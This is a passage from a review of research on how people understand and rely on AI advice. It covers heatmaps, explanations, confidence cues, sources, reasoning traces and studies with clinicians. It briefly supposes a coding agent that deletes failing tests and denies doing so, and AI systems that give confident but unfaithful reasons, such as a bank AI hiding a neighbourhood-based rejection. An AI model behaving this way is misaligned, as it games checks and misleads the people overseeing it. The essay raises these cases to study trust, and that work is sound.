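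The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a doctor can predict an aid's marks on familiar scans but wrongly thinks the aid responds to brightness. If a new machine produced brighter scans, the doctor would expect many more marks than the aid made. A prediction test on the old scans would not have revealed this mistake.

In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who described the right rule still predicted fewer than 16 lines correctly. Knowing that peaks and valleys matter may not help much if the heatmap partly covers the wrong ones. Another 23 people across all four groups wrote only about the heatmap, not the line beneath it. They may not have worked out what the colours were for.

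Earlier experiments with photographs had found no clear link between how faithful an explanation was and how well people predicted the model. People can recognise a bird with or without a good heatmap, so those experiments could not easily isolate what the explanation added. The jagged lines solve that problem, but the result is narrower because the simulated AI was always right and used one simple rule. A real system may rely on an irrelevant part of the picture, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight that part. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just didn't help.

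### Learning where a system goes wrong

A person can predict a system well and still fail to notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using a model that estimated New York apartment prices. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people could see how much weight it gave each fact, and others saw only the facts and the estimate. People predicted the model's estimates best when it used two facts and they could see the weights. But seeing the weights did not help them catch the model's large errors, and seemed to make them worse at it. The researchers suspected that people had too much information to attend to.

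This could happen because someone who knows the weights can use them to calculate the model's estimate, see that the numbers agree, and feel satisfied without considering whether the estimate makes sense for that apartment.

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues tested more directly whether people can learn where a system fails. Participants played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective, and could either accept an AI's answer or decide without it. According to Parakh and colleagues' summary, people formed accurate mental models of simple, consistent error boundaries, and their teams then did better.

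*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) notes that Bansal and colleagues used performance in the game to measure how accurate people's mental models were. This has the advantage of not relying on self-reports. But someone who knows where the AI fails can still score badly through carelessness or a taste for risk.

In a related paper from the same year, Bansal and colleagues found that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team of user and AI perform worse. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, all of one recognisable kind. Its user has learned to handle that kind without the AI, and gets those cases right. An updated version gets only ten cases wrong, five of the old kind and five of other kinds. The user still handles the old kind without the AI and accepts its answers on everything else, so the team now makes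 five errors where it previously made none.

Users could learn the new boundary, but that takes time and requires finding out that some of the answers they accepted were wrong. If a coding agent changes every few weeks, they may never have enough time. A supplier could help by telling users which kinds of case have got worse, since they can't tell this from a higher overall score.

There is still little evidence on which AI mistakes are hardest for people to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human–AI teams, notes that few researchers have compared different patterns of error. Experimental games also use objects with a few clear features, while real cases are messier.

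Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a more realistic task. People had to answer questions about what someone had said in a foreign language, and could either accept a machine translation or ask for a professional one. The researchers varied the quality of the machine translations to see how well people anticipated where the system had gone wrong.

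People improved with practice, especially if they knew some of the foreign language. Transcripts of the original speech also helped. But people mostly relied on surface signs of error, presumably such as sentences that made no sense. Those signs are absent when a mistranslation is fluent, as when "we cannot agree" becomes "we can agree" in English. Someone who knows a little of the language might notice in the transcript the "not" that the translation left out, which may be why language knowledge and transcripts both helped.

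### Guessing what a language model can do

A diagnostic aid does one job, so its users can learn when it errs by seeing more cases of the same kind. People use language models for almost anything and can't try out every task first, so they have to guess from what they have seen. Someone who watches a model draft a good contract may conclude that it can also check one.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes a person's belief about whether it will get another right. They call this the *human generalization function*. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements, covering 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. The judgements followed patterns regular enough for the researchers to predict them with language-processing software.

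A model can fail on an easy question after solving a hard one, so a good answer can persuade someone to use the model on a question it will get wrong. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

An invented example shows how that is possible. A weak model makes so many obvious mistakes that people trust it with only 30 of 100 questions, and it gets 29 of them right. People find a stronger model more impressive, so they trust it with 80, and it gets 72 right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the stronger model scores 64 and the weak model 28. But if a wrong answer loses 20 points, the weak model scores 9 and the stronger one scores −88. The weak model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is more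 than about six times the reward for a right one.

The models in that study are now old, and their successors make fewer mistakes. That alone would not remove the problem, because people also raise their expectations. It matters whether the remaining mistakes fall where people expect them, which developers could measure separately from accuracy.

Having a model explain its answers might help people predict what it will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a counterfactual test in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. They were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and 63.4% of the time with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

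With explanations, people became far more confident but barely more accurate. The way the question was altered affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. When the researchers adjusted a point on a scale in the question, people were right 82% of the time even without an explanation. When they reversed an assumption in the question, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. Both figures are worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no prediction, so people must have often expected the opposite of what GPT-4 did on these questions, and the explanations did little to correct this.

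With only 28 people, a small real benefit would be hard to detect. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask other language models to make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes tests of this kind in which explanations improved predictions more on tasks that required a skill than on tasks that required knowledge. It also describes a result in which a model's written reasoning helped with predictions much more than lists of the words that had influenced its answer.

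We may not be able to learn much about people from such results. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can make the predictions without using the explanation. For example, it may be able to work out the answer itself, and many models give similar answers. In the experiment with 28 people, a language model that stood in for them matched their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

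With that caution, the automated tests suggest that explanations can make some predictors worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two language models to explain their own behaviour and used five other models, from small to very capable, as the predictors. Before the training, the explanations did not help the predictors. Afterwards, they helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific statements about what would change their answers, and these were often wrong.

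A strong predictor could already predict the other model's behavior fairly well, and a wrong explanation could make its predictions worse. Experienced users might be misled in the same way. For example, a programmer who has worked with a coding agent for a year and knows that it tends to delete failing tests might believe the agent when it says it never would. Nobody has shown that people react this way. The paper also cites another team that found explanations useful on different tasks, so the result may depend on what the models have to explain.

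### Teaching people how a system works

An organisation can train people before they start using a system, instead of explaining each output. Evidence from older machines suggests this can help. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood how it worked were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only which buttons to press. In another experiment, people who learned how a music recommender worked formed more accurate mental models of it and were happier with its recommendations.

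Rismani and colleagues expected a similar benefit for users of a writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave each up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. Whenever the writer pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake, such as a verb that did not agree with its subject.

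Before they began, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked. They learned, for example, that the program filtered a language model's suggestions before displaying any. This second group did better on questions about how the assistant worked.

In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% for those who didn't. In the full experiment, however, the people who had learned how the assistant worked wrote letters with more mistakes per word, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word, yet found the assistant easier to use. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

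Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much, or may have focused more on what a suggestion said than on its grammar. The video may also have contributed, because someone who learns that a program filters its suggestions could reasonably assume that it filters out the bad ones.

The result is surprising enough to need repeating with more people. Two-thirds of those who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. The researchers found no sign that native language explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but 48 people are too few to be sure. The longer video may also have tired people more.

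Still, the difference from cruise control makes sense. A driver who knows that the system follows the car in front can work out what it may do when that car turns off the road. Knowing that a language model writes the suggestions does not help anyone see that "the customers was happy" is wrong. In interviews afterwards, the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so the main problem was that they didn't keep checking, rather than that they didn't know the assistant made mistakes. A lesson about how it works did not make them check. This fits Kieras and Bovair's finding about control panels that knowing how a device works helps when people can infer from it what to do.

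### Feeling that one understands

In several of these experiments, how well people felt they understood a system had little relation to how well they could predict what it would do. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on people's ratings of their own understanding, which are by far the easiest measure to collect.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked 128 people to look at seven charts that showed how AI systems had reached their results. The systems' tasks included estimating heart attack risk and finding faults in circuit boards. Each person saw the charts both with and without a written explanation from GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

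Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts, with the largest gains among people who seldom used such charts. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model gave similar results. People whose feeling of understanding rose more also tended to gain more trust, and statistically this link accounted for nearly all of the gain in trust.

Participants in the experiment did not have to predict an output or find a mistake. Truss and colleagues therefore accept two interpretations of their results, both of which would produce the same ratings. The explanations may have helped people understand, or they may have created an "illusion" of understanding because they sounded logical.

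Some of what participants read could have raised their trust without telling them anything about how the system worked. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end each explanation with how the chart "helps real users" and to mention any improvement in accuracy reported in the original study. The text about circuit boards, for example, said that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to think the heatmaps are useful, but a person could read it and have no better idea of which boards the system would reject.

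In the experiment with jagged lines, Baer and colleagues collected both ratings and predictions, so the two can be compared. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps that were only 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although that group's predictions were hardly better than guesses. Some people noticed that something was wrong, since fewer claimed to understand, but many did not, and the task did not force them to.

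Among people with fully correct heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, though the relationship was weak to moderate. It mostly disappeared among people with poorer heatmaps. Even in the group with fully correct heatmaps, it held mainly among those who predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly. Among the other 28 people in that group, higher ratings did not indicate better scores. An employer who used such ratings to decide which staff needed more training would be unlikely to identify the right people.

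## Experiments on judging whether a single output is right

Someone who can predict what an AI system will output still has to decide whether to act on it. To study that decision, researchers give people a series of cases with an AI's advice on each, and count how often people accept the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Explanations have more often led people to accept more advice, both right and wrong, than helped them tell the two apart. Many researchers had hoped for the second result.

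### How researchers score reliance

In the simplest design, a participant sees a case and the AI's advice together and makes one decision. Some participants also see an explanation. The researchers know the correct answers and often choose in advance which cases the AI will get wrong. Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
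| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Researchers score the two rows separately because total accuracy can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice, so they get 68 cases right. With explanations, they accept 90% of both and get 74 right. Their accuracy rises by six points, though they still accept right and wrong advice at the same rate.

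A person whose final answer matches the AI's may not have relied on it, since they might have chosen that answer anyway. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had participants answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. This two-step design focuses on cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

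Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, used this design with 283 people, who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the AI was right on 11 of the 15 students, or 73%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

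*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues against scoring people by outcomes. A loan officer might accept the same AI advice on two applicants with identical records, then see one repay and the other default. The officer would score one success and one failure for the same decision. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person can know at the time. This standard is fairer to the officer but harder to apply, because researchers have to estimate both chances. Luck largely evens out over many cases, so outcome scores are still useful for comparing groups.

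### Explanations and agreement

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions with an AI's explained advice than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much better than the people. In one, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would have raised their score.

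Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer 20 reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants worked without help, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, and for law questions it was a short argument. Participants learned the correct answer after each case, and those judging reviews earned a bonus if they clearly beat the AI.

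People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than unaided people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, unaided people got 82% right, the AI 84%, and the team 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the team's accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

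On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to see. People may have stopped deferring to the AI after a few obvious ones. If so, explanations are less persuasive to people who already know the answer, though those people also need them less.

The researchers also had the AI give the case for the other answer whenever it had low confidence in its own. People then agreed less with these low-confidence answers, but the team's accuracy did not rise significantly. Better-written explanations did not make people more accurate either, although on beer reviews 70% of people who saw explanations chosen by a human expert found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

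The confidence figures may have contributed to the teams' success. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews with lower confidence figures, so people could use a low figure to spot likely mistakes. The researchers had first adjusted the figures to match the AI's real accuracy, because the raw ones were poor. Even after the adjustment, the eighth mistake was among the reviews with higher figures. Nobody in the experiment saw advice without a confidence figure, so we can't tell how much the figures helped.

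### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that explanations often fail because people seldom make the effort to work through each one. Instead, people form a general impression of how good the AI is, and the mere presence of explanations improves that impression. Medicine uses *cognitive forcing functions*, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, to interrupt quick judgements of this kind.

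The experiment showed 199 participants photographs of meals. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In two ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In three forcing designs, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

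| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. People with no AI still did far better on those meals. The forcing designs did not improve accuracy overall, because thinking first also made people reject some good advice. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones.

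People found the forcing designs more complex. They rated them slightly lower on average for trust and preference, though these differences could be due to chance. But the people who most liked and trusted a design tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose between designs by asking its users would risk choosing the one that misleads them most. The forcing designs helped most among people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's accuracy on the full task of choosing an ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to 6% for other people.

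### Making answers cheaper to check

If people avoid effort, another solution is to make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a choice between doing the task alone, checking the AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked. In the earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. The theory predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

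Five experiments with a total of 731 people tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time and explained each choice with a line from the start to the chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice. The line made no difference in small mazes, which the researchers expected because anyone could solve those, and no clear difference in medium-sized mazes, which they did not expect. When written directions ("left, up, right") replaced the line, people accepted wrong answers as often as they did with no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a line that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted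 fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

These results are evidence against the idea that overreliance is an unavoidable bias, because people did check when checking was easy and worth the effort. But the explanations contained a visible sign of every mistake, which few real AI systems can reliably provide.

Fok and Weld generalize this, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person *verify* the answer. They compare the maze to the many puzzles in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. An answer to where Einstein was born is also quick to check if the AI highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names the town. Highlighted words in a film review look similar on the screen, but they don't let the reader verify the AI's judgment of whether the review is positive.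 If a review praises the special effects for three sentences and ends by calling the film terrible, highlights on the praise show what the AI responded to, but the reader can discover the mistake only by reading the whole review.

In support, Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. In 24 of them, the explanations did not allow people to verify the answer. In 21 of those, the team failed to beat the better of its two members, and in the other three the team did just as well without explanations. In the remaining five results, the explanations did allow verification, and the team beat both members. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and there were only five successes.

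The ability to verify also comes in degrees. A line that covers 90% of a route through a maze would probably still help. A line through a wall shows that the route is impossible, but the person still has to find the right one. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a route to one exit would be useless, while routes to all three would let the person verify the answer.

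An explanation that shows only how an AI reached its answer can reassure a person when the AI is wrong for a plausible reason, or lead them to reject a correct answer that the AI reached for a bad reason. For some decisions, no explanation can prove that the answer is right. A judge, for example, cannot verify today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations will do little to make such decisions more accurate, although many of the systems that people most want explained make this kind of forecast.

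People also have to read an explanation before they can use it to check an output. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those who saw the explanation did not comply, though the researchers acknowledge that they hid the instruction too well. The AI's suggestion in that case also matched everyone's first answer, and people generally spent only about half as long on a suggestion when they already agreed with it. This is a sensible way to save effort, but when a person and the AI make the same mistake, nothing prompts the person to read the explanation that might reveal it.

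### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller, whose account of everyday explanation stressed contrasts, later concluded that most AI explanations defend the AI's choice when they should help people weigh the options they are considering. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and three chose Bluster. Yet nearly all AI advice resembles Bluster's, and even a contrastive explanation only defends the AI's choice against the alternatives.

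Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would give evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any. If a doctor suspected that a spot was a cyst, a diagnostic aid of this kind would list the features that fit a cyst and those that don't, then do the same for a tumour. It would not mark the spot as suspicious. Without a recommendation, the doctor has nothing to over-rely on and is less likely to fixate on one answer. Miller intends this for important, fairly rare decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore, so it would not suit an air-defence crew.

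Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested decision support based on *weight of evidence*, which compares how likely a feature is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. For example, if 60% of tumours have a ragged edge but only 10% of harmless spots do, a ragged edge is evidence for a tumour, by a ratio of six to one. People made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and they relied on the AI less. However, they also rejected or missed slightly more of what the AI got right.

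That last drawback could grow as AI improves. When an AI is much more accurate than the person, hiding its conclusion deprives the person of useful information, and they may weigh the evidence worse than the AI would have. Fok and Weld also class evaluative AI as a form of cognitive forcing, with the same demands on people's time and patience.

### How sure a language model sounds

The diagnostic aids and simulated advisers in these experiments could display their confidence as a number. Chatbots usually display only text, so users have to judge from the wording how far to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers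 compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

They used two measures. *Calibration error* is the gap between confidence and accuracy. To find it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, and average the gap across the groups, weighted by size:

error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|.

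Suppose a person is 90% confident in 60 answers, 60% of which are right, and 50% confident in another 40, 50% of which are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination, while people scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but this information was missing from the text people read. People were also less well calibrated than the models, mainly because they were too confident on the multiple-choice questions. Part of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5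 was right only 55% of the time, and someone who knew roughly how accurate it usually is would have expected more. This would not explain people's poor discrimination, however.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", as they should be. They were more confident in longer explanations, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that habitually writes more will therefore seem more reliable even if it isn't.

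Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases people's calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. A warning of doubt is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as a doctor who can order another scan.

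### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots commonly give reasons with their answers, and many now add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how each affects how much people rely on the answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. People also saw an answer to each question from a fictional model called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. Each person saw some answers with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both, and some with neither.

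| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues also found. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People were most confident, and rated Theta's justification highest, when they had both explanations and sources, although adding an explanation to the sources made them, if anything, slightly less accurate.

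Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. Some of the others found that a source contradicted Theta, and 45 people wrote afterwards that they had gone against Theta for that reason. Fok and Weld's argument would predict this benefit, because a good source lets people check the answer.

The experiment's conditions favored sources, though, because the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages even when Theta's answer was wrong. Sources would not protect people in this way if a chatbot took its mistake from a web page and cited that page. The researchers also chose questions that fewer than half of people in a trial run could answer. The wrong answers therefore sounded more plausible than the right ones, which explains why people given no explanation or source agreed with the wrong ones more often.

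Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. Contradictions can therefore make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but with only three such questions, some of the difference may also be due to the questions themselves.

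Linking claims more closely to evidence may change what people think of a model more than how they use its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that answers questions about research papers and links each claim in an answer to supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. The study was small, and some participants had little time to edit the answers. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a drop in trust as proof that people have become more careful.

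### Visible reasoning and conversation

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes this text, the *reasoning trace*, from the *reasoning representation*, the form in which the user sees it. The user may see the whole trace, a summary, or a branching diagram. These forms can differ greatly in how long they take to read and how easily users can spot a mistake.

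Researchers designed reasoning traces to improve the model's answers, and companies increasingly show them to users as explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) divided people into five groups, including one that saw only the model's answers, one that also saw the trace, and one that saw a summary of the trace. Half of the answers were wrong, so a person who accepted every answer would be right 50% of the time. Researchers can therefore tell whether a trace informs people or merely persuades them, since a persuasive trace will raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The results from Steyvers and colleagues on length suggest that traces will persuade. But a trace may also contain a contradiction or a faulty step that a short answer would hide, and a reader who knows the subject could use that flaw as people used the line through the maze wall.

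*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares reasoning written with the user in mind with a model's standard reasoning. It measures how often people correctly judge an answer right or wrong and, because users can also argue with a chatbot, how often their feedback leads the model to correct a wrong answer. The second measure covers a step that participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment could not manage, which was going from suspecting an answer to getting a better one.

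A conversation might also let people ask for the information they need to check an answer. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested this with 42 people who predicted how many bicycles a city would rent out in a given hour. They had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Everyone could see graphs of how the model used each fact, such as the temperature or the time of day. Half could ask a chat assistant about the graphs, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers.

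Participants first practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made predictions without feedback or assistance. Their predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model, so they had learned to correct some of its errors. They also identified where the model went wrong 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. But the chat assistant's users did no better than the others, and neither group used its assistance much. These results are early, and the trial was so small that it could only have detected a large difference. It also can't show that the graphs helped, because everyone had them, and participants may have been able to correct the model using only common sense about cycling in the wind.

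### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be *faithful* to how it reached that answer. To produce Theta's explanations, Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend and asked it why that answer was correct. ChatGPT argued for all 12 wrong answers as well as the 12 right ones. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model chose its answer first and wrote the explanation in reply to a second request. The explanation therefore could not have led to the answer, and it may not have described how the model chose it.

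*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* does not treat reasoning traces as faithful records of a model's internal computation, although a trace comes before the answer and so can influence it. A model can use information that its trace leaves out, and some newer methods do part of the reasoning in the model's internal numbers, without producing any text.

The prediction experiments give more reason for doubt. GPT-4's explanations barely helped people predict its answers to altered questions, and the two models that researchers trained to explain themselves were often wrong about what would change their answers. These results show that a model can give a confident but wrong account of its own reasons. They don't show how often the best current models do this, and the rate probably varies with the task.

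Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its answer matters less than whether it helps the person verify that answer. A mathematician can accept a proof from a language model if every step holds, even if the model found the result in some other way. A faithful explanation may be useless if, for example, it lists thousands of numerical weights. They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what a system is good at. A programmer who wants to know whether a coding agent will repeat a mistake needs to know the mistake's real cause, and a plausible but false account will mislead them.

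Faithfulness also matters when the person has to judge the reason itself. Suppose a bank's AI rejects an applicant because of the neighbourhood they live in, but gives their short credit history as the reason. The loan officer can confirm that the credit history is short, but this would make the officer more confident in the decision and hide what they most needed to know, that the AI rejected the applicant because of their neighbourhood.

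## Experiments with professionals and with simulated teams

Researchers recruited most participants in the reliance experiments online and gave them tasks that needed no special training. Professionals can check more of an AI system's advice. A radiologist, for example, can compare a mark the system makes on a scan with thousands of earlier scans. If Fok and Weld are right that advice helps people who can verify it, radiologists should be better than people without training at telling correct marks from incorrect ones. Researchers have tested doctors, programmers, chess players and military crews, mostly in simulations.

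### Experienced doctors and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

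| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The table may overstate the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right ones, so some of the drop comes from losing correct help.

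In a trial in 2022 and early 2023, Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. Each clinician judged two written cases without AI, as a baseline, then six with an AI model's output. For three of the six, the researchers used a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining the model's output, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes.

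Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The smaller drop with heatmaps could easily be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore rules out heatmaps as a full remedy for a biased model, though they may have helped a little.

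Heatmaps added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy once they had an AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap.

Doctors can also use AI too little. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but using it did not improve their accuracy on average. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiologists gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposed letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and showing its advice on the rest only when the doctor is unsure. This would reduce both kinds of mistake if confidence were a good guide to who is right, but Peng and colleagues'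 theorem gives reason to doubt that.

### Doctors with language models

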